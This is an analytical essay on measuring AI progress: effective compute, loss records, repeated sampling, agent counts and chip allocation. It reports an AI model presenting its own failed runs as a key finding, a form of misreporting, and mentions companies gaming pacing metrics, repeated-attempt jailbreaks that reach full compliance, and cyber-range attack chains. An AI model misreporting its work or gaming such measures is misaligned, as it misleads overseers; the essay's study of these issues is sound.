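Loss is a convenient measure because it changes smoothly with compute, but it misses much of what developers now do to improve models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. Its own guess is that overall progress in methods was closer to 4.5-fold a year, and that the gain in loss alone had recently been somewhat below threefold, as developers turned to better data and to reinforcement learning, which trains a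 model by rewarding successful answers. Over three years, threefold annual growth compounds to 27-fold, and 4.5-fold growth to 91-fold.

The effective-compute multiplier between two models can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by loss or by capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3, which reasons at length before answering, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The multiplier from GPT-4o to o3 is about 1 when measured by loss, but when measured by capability it is the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to grow to raise its score by 22 points.

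The ambiguity matters in practice because AI companies use effective compute in their safety policies. Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes two of these policies in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. OpenAI promised to test its models for danger whenever effective compute more than doubled, but didn't define the term. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improved techniques, and suggested tracking it by loss. But Anthropic didn't specify which techniques belong to the baseline, what model size to use for the comparison, or how to treat improvements that don't change loss. Two people could therefore apply the rule honestly and disagree about whether a new model required testing.

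Larsen proposes running the detailed tests when a model's score on a simple benchmark rises by a set amount. He concedes that a company could hold that score down on purpose, but it could do the same to any measure of effective compute based on a benchmark.

### The multiplier depends on scale

A single multiplier assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates software progress from a general capability index, starts with a simple model:

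capability = k × log(training compute) + b

If better methods raise b, the whole line moves up, and the saving in compute is the same at every size. If they raise k, the line becomes steeper, and developers with larger budgets gain more.

Sanderson and colleagues tested the distinction on nanoGPT, a small language model, at two sizes. They called an improvement compute-independent if it helped about equally at both sizes, as better ways of representing word order do. Together, these improvements gave a gain of up to 3.5. They called other improvements compute-dependent because they should help mainly in large runs. These made the smaller model worse and brought the larger one roughly level with the baseline. That trend fits the theory, but neither model was large enough to show a benefit.

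Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, and the mathematics shows why it can keep growing. Suppose each method's loss approaches a floor, and the remaining gap shrinks as a power of compute:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−α)

If two methods share a floor but have different exponents α, equating their losses gives

gain ∝ (compute used by the new method)^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is constant. If the new exponent is 1.25 times the old one, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

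To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes more compute. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77 times as efficient. For most improvements to the transformer since 2017, the efficiency gain did not grow with compute, and together these improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10.

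They then reconstructed progress up to 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360), or 88%, of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs, so a developer with little compute would have gained less than a factor of 100 from all the improvements together.

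When a gain grows with scale, the *rate* of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. If the transformer's gain over an LSTM grows as the fourth root of compute, it rises by 42% a year. Measured against the previous year's transformer, progress in methods is zero, which is correct because the design hasn't changed.

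An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. It estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 from the results of hundreds of published models. When Ho and colleagues allowed the exponents to change over time, the effect was negligible. But later models also tended to use more compute, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effect of a later date from that of a larger run. Gundlach and colleagues varied model size directly, which is better evidence that scale matters. The size of the effect at the frontier is far less certain, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The total of 3,360 depends on extrapolating to a model with 70 billion, about 2,400 times as large.

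*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers this problem in forecasts where AI takes over AI research. A common model sets capability equal to A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers calculate it as the improvement that compute does not explain, just as economists estimate productivity from the growth that labour and capital do not explain. If past algorithmic improvements helped mainly because training runs were growing, the calculated A includes some of the benefit of that growth. A sudden leap in algorithms would then raise capability less than the model predicts until developers had enough compute to exploit it.

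### When no amount of the old method is enough

The ratio has no finite value if the old method can never match the new one. Suppose an old method's loss is now 2.10 and approaches a floor of 2.00 as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.1. Halving the gap to the floor, which lowers the loss to 2.05, takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much compute. Reaching 2.01 takes ten billion times as much, and no amount reaches 2.00. A new method that achieves 2.01 has a compute-equivalent gain of ten billion, and one that achieves 1.99 has an infinite gain, although their losses differ by only 0.02.

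Larsen makes the same objection using LSTMs. If their performance levels off on some test, switching to transformers could count as a million-fold increase in effective compute even if the practical difference is small. Large multipliers can also reflect real advances. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that comparing a new capability with earlier methods sometimes produces an "astronomical number" with little meaning. It also suggests that the 44-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's level of performance may greatly understate progress in image recognition, because it covers only a capability that already existed.

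### The case for a rough common unit

Defenders of effective compute can accept these objections and still use the measure over short periods. In Davidson's example, the gain of 3.3 is too high for a forecast in which compute stays fixed, because part of the gain comes from the larger 2026 run. To correct for this, the company would use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, the corrected gain is 2.5.

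Davidson expects the real bias to be smaller because he thinks AI companies compare their methods every few months, when compute has grown only a little. His example is mixture of experts, a design in which a model applies only some of its parameters to each token. Suppose it gives a gain of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that adopts it early records a gain of 1.1. After that, both methods in each comparison use the design, so the measured gains leave out its growing benefit. Davidson is guessing about how companies make these comparisons, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

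With this solution, however, a chain of short comparisons can give a different total from one long comparison over the same years. Both are valid, but a forecaster can't combine a rate from one with a baseline from the other.

A common unit also lets forecasters compare unlike things, such as a planned data centre and a year of research on algorithms. Separate forecasts for every benchmark would be more exact, but each would stop being useful once models reached the top of that test. Errors in the estimated rate of progress matter more over longer periods. Forecasts that assume 3-fold and 4.5-fold annual progress differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 58 after ten. Effective compute is therefore a reasonable way to compare one generation of models with the next, but a poor basis for claims about the next decade.

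### The falling price of a fixed score

Researchers can avoid the need for an imaginary training run by recording what it costs to reach a certain score on a test and how quickly that cost falls. In September 2026 Roodman and Emberson, of Epoch AI, estimated that it had fallen about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a roughly 13-fold fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, reports that this is four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries.

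This estimate concerns serving at a fixed quality, and it is good evidence about what buyers pay. As a measure of software progress it is less clear, because a price also includes the cost of hardware and the seller's margin:

price of an answer = operations per answer × cost per operation × markup

The factors in this table are invented, but they show how several changes could produce a 13-fold fall.

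| Change over one year | Price falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| A smaller model gives equally good answers | 3.0 |
| Serving software keeps the chips busier | 1.6 |
| Chip time costs less per rated operation | 1.5 |
| Markup falls from 3.6 times cost to 2 times | 1.8 |
| All four together | 13 |

Only the first two changes, a combined factor of 4.8, let existing chips produce more answers. If the world's rated compute also grows 2.6-fold, it could supply about 12 times as many such answers (4.8 × 2.6). Treating the whole price fall as a software gain would overstate the increase as 34-fold (13 × 2.6). Cheaper chip time is one reason companies can buy more chips, so the growth in compute already includes some of its effect, and a lower markup adds no capacity.

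Changes in profit margins can distort the estimate. Progress looks faster than it is when a company cuts prices to win customers, and slower when it keeps its savings as profit. The result also depends on the test, because a cheap model trained with a well-known test in mind may match an older model's score but do worse at other work. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of using the newest models, since it holds the score fixed while buyers may move on to harder tasks.

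### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. AI companies usually keep these figures secret, but Pachocki proposed that developers use them to agree on limits to how far they advance before they can better understand and monitor their models.

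Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. Cotra and colleagues plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Thirteen points are few for estimating two slopes and a break, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

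If loss falls seven times as fast, effective compute does not necessarily grow seven times as fast, because the conversion depends on how far the loss is above its floor, which nobody knows. The table uses the power law with an invented exponent of 0.1.

| Gap between loss and floor at the start of the year | Growth in effective compute if loss falls by 0.022 | Growth if loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
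| 0.5 | 1.6× | 42× |
| 1.0 | 1.2× | 5.5× |

Both rows describe a large acceleration, but the faster growth rate could be 5.5-fold or 42-fold. The figures also combine better methods with larger training runs, which a plot of loss against release date alone cannot separate. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5.

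Mowshowitz also says the measurements may be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the older and newer figures may not be comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI describes its test sample as small.

A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model assigns that letter a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch this obvious trick but worry about subtler ones.

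Even if the measurements are sound, the acceleration may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then fell sharply. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss will fall more slowly than it has since February once the backlog runs out. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, but that the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. Both the catch-up account and a more general acceleration remain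 plausible.

Techkoll reports no matching break in general measures of capability, as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index both continued on their earlier trends. METR researchers have suggested that loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while capability tests let the model write many tokens before it answers. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved for years by using those tokens better, with little change in loss, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. In 2026, more of the progress would have come from pretraining. If so, capability could have risen steadily, and multiplying its growth rate by seven would be a mistake.

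## Throughput and capability: what more attempts can and cannot do

Effective compute counts better software as extra hardware. Many forecasts also count extra hardware as greater ability. *counting agis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the chips needed to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei assumes that every copy is already highly capable. A bolder version of the argument drops that assumption and holds that a million runs of a model might do a task that one run can't.

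For volume to replace capability in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Each attempt has some chance of success, however small.
2. The attempts are independent, so a failure does not make the next failure more likely.
3. A person or a program can recognize a success among the failures.
4. There is time to retry the task, or a way to split it into parts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

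chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%. This makes large numbers of agents look powerful in theory, but the formula applies to a single task, and forecasters usually know only an average success rate across many tasks.

### Why the average success rate misleads

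The table shows three invented sets of tasks. In each set, the average chance of success per attempt is 0.001.

| Attempts at each task | Solved if every task has p = 0.001 | Solved if p is spread evenly from 0 to 0.002 | Solved if one task in ten has p = 0.01 and the rest have zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57% | 10% |
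| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 10% |

A tester who made ten attempts at each task could not tell these sets apart, yet at a thousand attempts the results differ sixfold.

With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 attempts at each, a model succeeds about 1,000 times in every column. Those successes cover 632 different tasks if all tasks are equally hard, but only 100 tasks, about ten times each, if one task in ten is possible. In the accounting identity, this difference appears in the share of successes that are new.

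### The repeated-sampling experiments

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems the models of that time could solve with repeated attempts. They gave models problems in mathematics, programming and software repair, collected up to 10,000 separate answers to each, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

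The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in public software projects. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. A curve fitted to the DeepSeek results suggests that the weaker model would need about 40 attempts per bug to match the stronger system's single-attempt result.

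Several attempts with one model could also cost less than a single attempt with another. Five DeepSeek attempts per fault cost $10.80 for the whole set and fixed 29.6% of the faults, while single attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. At the same DeepSeek price per attempt, 250 attempts per fault would cost $540, 50 times as much as five, for slightly less than twice as many repairs.

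Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that which one did better with the same number of operations depended on the task. The small model always solved more of the mathematics problems in at least one attempt, but the large one almost always did better on programming contests.

These gains are much smaller than the formula predicts when every problem is assigned the model's average chance of success. The last column below shows the predicted coverage.

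| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repair | 15.9% | 29.6% with 5 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repair | 15.9% | 56% with 250 | nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 | nearly 100% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of these curves. They reanalysed the answers that Pythia models had given to 128 mathematics problems, along with repeated attempts to make several companies' models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem taken alone, the results followed the formula, and the chance of continued failure fell exponentially. Averaged over all the problems, progress was much slower and followed a power law:

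−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The exponent b depends on how many problems have a tiny chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the number of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. If these small chances are evenly spread, b = 1, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. With more very hard problems, b is smaller. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b is 1 and 32 times as many if b is 0.2.

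The figures from Brown and colleagues imply a b of roughly 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics and 0.2 for DeepSeek on software repair. Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the DeepSeek curve continued and an operator used all that growth for extra attempts, coverage would rise from 56% to about 65%. This calculation is rough because it relies on two points on the curve, but it fits the evidence much better than assuming a 4.6-fold rise in faults repaired.

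Some results did not follow a power law. One small Llama model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. Because no requests were hard enough to hold down the average, the attackers' success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

At the other extreme, none of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on programming contests solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, probably because their training text contained little code. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce every correct program. The requirement that each attempt has "some chance" is therefore almost always met, and meeting it is little evidence that more attempts will help in practice. Whether repeated attempts are likely to succeed depends on how large p is compared with one divided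 by the number of attempts someone can make.

Forecasting the result of a very large number of attempts is hard for the same reason. The outcome depends on problems that a smaller test recorded as complete failures. Schaeffer and colleagues account for these problems by fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and the count of problems with no successes. On artificial data, this method's error in b was about a tenth of the error from extending the average curve.

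### Whether attempts are independent

Brown and colleagues ran every attempt at a problem with the same instructions and without access to earlier answers. The attempts differed only because a model chooses each token partly at random. For a given problem, the attempts are therefore independent and have the same chance of success.

Each failed attempt is evidence that the model cannot do the task. In the set where one task in ten is possible, the chance that a given task is possible falls from 10% before any attempt to about 4% after 100 failures and about 1 in 200,000 after 1,000. Copies of a model have the same training, so if one fails for lack of knowledge, the rest usually will too.

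Varying the attempts can help. Brown and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that gave the model different descriptive tags on different attempts. Separate users also bring different instructions and targets. An agent that can see why earlier attempts failed may have a better chance than one that starts afresh, so independence isn't always desirable.

### Recognizing a success

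Coverage counts a problem as solved even if only one answer in 10,000 is right, which assumes a perfect judge can pick that answer out. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing without such a judge, using the small Llama 3 model's answers to a set of mathematics problems: a majority vote, scoring by a separate model, and a vote weighted by those scores.

| | 100 answers per problem | 10,000 answers per problem |
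|---|---|---|
| At least one answer is right | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| The chosen answer is right (best method) | 40.5% | 41.4% |

A hundred times as many attempts raised the useful result by less than one percentage point. Voting gains little from more attempts because extra answers only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If the model usually makes the same mistake, voting selects that mistake. The scoring model could in theory have found the rare right answers, but it did little better than voting.

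In formal mathematics, proof checkers can identify correct attempts because they accept a proof only if every step follows. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the repair problems, the tests gave different verdicts on the same code. In the programming contests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected known correct solutions. Answer keys can also be wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems, the larger Llama model failed to solve just one within 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to that problem was incorrect.

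A checker that accepts some wrong answers does more damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 10% of its attempts, about 92% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right in only 0.1% of its attempts, about 9% of the accepted answers are correct, because roughly ten wrong answers pass for every right one. More attempts produce more accepted answers of both kinds but leave these proportions unchanged. A weak model run many times therefore needs a much stricter checker than a strong model run a few times.

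Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that finding software flaws often suits many parallel searches. It cites the startup AISLE, which says that even some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. On that evidence, many attempts by weaker models might match much of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. But Mythos Preview is also good at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A working exploit shows that the flaw is real, so people spend less time on false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better than from finding more flaws on a fixed budget.

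### Retrying and splitting a task

Retrying helps when one success is enough. But many tasks need a long series of steps to go right, and extra copies don't help with those unless someone can check the work along the way.

If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Two complete attempts raise this to 23%. If a checker can examine each step and the agent may redo a failed step once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82% of the time. This takes 22 steps of work on average, compared with 40 for two complete attempts.

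More attempts can make up for low reliability when only the best result counts, but not when every attempt must succeed. Games are a clear example because a win is obvious and a player can always start again. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, won 98% of its runs of the card strategy game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest. At a 17% success rate, ten runs have an 84% chance of including at least one win, but the chance of winning all ten is about 2 in 100 million. At 98%, the chance of winning all ten is 82%.

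Time and money also limit repeated attempts. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites Artificial Analysis figures showing that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per benchmark task. At those averages, a thousand attempts at one task would cost about $27,000 and take 45 minutes in parallel or about a month in sequence. Attempts can run in parallel only if none needs the results of another.

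In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) uses this kind of evidence to argue that more agents mainly add speed. They get through a list of manageable problems faster, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop. He points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. This comparison is weaker than it looks because experiments also need chips and people to plan them, and the newer experiments may have been larger or better designed.

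There is also a prominent counterexample to the claim that swarms are useful only for easy work. In his introduction to the essay, the blog's host, Noah Smith, notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This single success doesn't show how the chance of solving such problems grows with the number of agents, and a much smaller swarm of the same model might have managed it.

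### Longer attempts and token budgets

An operator can let each attempt run longer instead of making more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to measure the effect of longer attempts. An agent starts on the network with an objective and has to find and carry out a chain of attacks without help. The institute scores it by the average number of steps it completes.

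In Epoch AI's compilation of the results, most models had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had 10 million, but its performance levelled off long before it reached that limit, so a budget of 100 million would probably have made no difference. A larger budget helps only a model that can keep making progress, so the benefit of more tokens depends on capability.

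On the Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the other models can't do the task. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost at least $800 before any discount for repeated text, so 100 attempts would cost at least $80,000.

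Published scores also differ in the number of attempts they cover. The institute reports success per attempt on its security challenges, while OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts on its own cyber ranges. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score 10% by the first method and 81% by the second, so the two scores can't be compared directly as measures of capability.

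### How many agents the chips could run

The largest published estimate of volume is Li and Bye's October 2026 projection. It multiplies the number of GB300-equivalent chips that memory supply allows through 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

An agent running day and night works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job. Multiplying the number of agents by 4.2 therefore gives the number of full-time workers who would work the same hours.

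| Model | Agents at once | Equivalent in full-time working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | about 130–250 million workers |
| Range for leading models | 30–170 million | about 140–700 million workers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion workers |

The agent counts come from *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, which gives an upper figure of 720 million workers, while Li and Bye give 700 million. The conversion for Fable 5 uses rounded counts, so its lower end falls slightly below 140 million. For comparison, Li and Bye put the number of US knowledge workers at about 100 million.

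The choice of model changes the total more than anything else. Wccftech gives a figure of 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300. If Li and Bye used a similar rate, the 1.9 billion agents correspond to about 33 million chips. Each chip can run only one or two Fable 5 agents, so an operator can run between 32 and 63 DeepSeek agents in place of one Fable 5 agent. If attempts take equally long, DeepSeek produces more successes on any task where its chance of success is more than about a thirtieth of Fable 5's. But its successes may be duplicates, and someone has to sort through many more failures to find them.

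The rate of 57.5 agents per chip comes from the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, so it doesn't measure whether agents succeed at their tasks.

The projection also includes chips that companies may not have installed by the end of 2027, since data centres take time to build. It assumes that all these chips run agents, leaving none for training.

### Why running hours are not working hours

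A person usually has something to show for a week's work, but an agent may run for a week and produce nothing usable, at the same cost as a successful run. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the projected chips served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. If those totals refer to the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, they imply a price of about $50 per agent-hour. O'Shei's figures for Fable 5.2 imply about $35, so failed hours are not a negligible expense at either price.

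Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI models could do. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centres and planning research. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

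*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

The missing requirements were often the difficult ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart that was supposed to follow Epoch AI's style. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

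In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with those two models and four others. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index.

Epoch AI allowed one attempt per task in the October round. Allowing a hundred would help only if the best could be identified, and no program can check a research plan or a graphic the way a proof checker checks a proof. If the model choosing among the attempts has poor judgement about the same things that made the work fail, people would have to read all hundred, because the model may pass over the best one or even prefer its own output to better work by a person.

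The time people spend checking can cancel the saving. If a person needs h hours to do a task, c hours to check an agent's attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

human hours saved per finished task = h − c/p

For a four-hour task that takes one hour to check, an agent that succeeds half the time saves two hours. One that succeeds a fifth of the time wastes an hour, however cheap its chips are. The agent saves time only if p is greater than c/h. (The formula treats failed attempts as worthless. A flawed draft can still help someone who knows how to fix it.)

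Gains can come quickly once a model passes that threshold. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

On some tasks, an agent can already do several hours of human work in one hour. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared 12 junior accountants with Claude Opus 5 on four accounting tasks for Mercor, a company that sells expert evaluations of AI. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Mercor had simplified the tasks and defined them clearly, and 20 successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. Still, on tasks like these an agent could do at least three hours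 of an accountant's work in one hour, so Epoch AI's conversion into full-time workers would be too low. The same conversion is far too high for the research planning in Epoch AI's own test, where no model produced acceptable work.

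## Competing uses of the same chips, misuse included

Li and Bye's projection assumes that every chip runs agents. Companies that own or rent AI chips also use them to train models, test research ideas and answer ordinary chat requests, and a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. The total stock of chips is therefore a poor measure of how much compute any single use receives.

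### How the leading developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, on both owned and rented chips. It bases the estimates on the companies' accounts, their statements about electrical power, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
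|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide at about that time. The rest includes chips used by other developers and cloud customers, chips running Google's and Meta's other products, and chips not yet installed. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own enormous fleets and don't disclose what share goes to the AI labs. OpenAI probably had more compute than Google DeepMind, but the two ranges overlap too much to be sure.

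OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users. Research had taken a larger share in 2024. When the split changes, each use grows at a different rate from the total. If we assume research took 70% in 2024 and apply each year's split to year-end capacity, research compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 and inference compute 7.5-fold, while total compute grew 4.5-fold. A forecaster who applied the total growth rate to inference would have underestimated inference compute by 40%.

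Only a small part of the research half goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Final runs can take a small share because OpenAI has enough chips to finish them quickly. Half of its compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips would perform roughly 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. A run ten times as large would take about five weeks.

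A developer can make its next final training run several times larger without buying more chips if it postpones experiments. The size of the largest run depends on this choice as well as on the stock of chips, so chip sales predict it less well than they predict the total amount of research.

### How quickly chips can change jobs

A company can usually switch its own chips from one use to another within minutes, by stopping one program, loading another model's parameters into memory and starting again. User demand varies during the day, so a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour can run experiments on some of them at quieter times. Developers can also shift demand to those quieter times. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times.

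The network between chips limits how easily they can move between training and serving. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so all of them need fast links to one another. Serving needs fast links only among the chips that share a copy of the model, such as the 72 in a rack. A large training cluster can therefore be used for serving, but a hundred small clusters in different places can't easily be used to train one large model.

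SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, is trying to use separate chips for training and for serving users. According to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly asked to rent chips elsewhere to serve Grok's users, so that the company could use the part of its Colossus 2 data centre that it has not leased to others only for training. Musk wanted only GB300s that already had power, with good software support and physical security.

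Moving chips between companies takes much longer because of contracts. For most of 2026, nearly all new capacity went to large AI developers and cloud companies on contracts of up to five years, and the market for leases of less than three years almost stopped. SpaceX's leases are unusually flexible. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that collects press and analysts' reports, either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and others on 90 days' notice.

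### A shortage in May and falling rents in November

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of compute was probably near, if it had not already begun. It compared the supply of tokens with several indirect measures of demand. It estimated demand at current prices to be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, and supply to be between 500 million and 20 billion. These ranges overlap, so the estimated levels alone don't establish a shortage.

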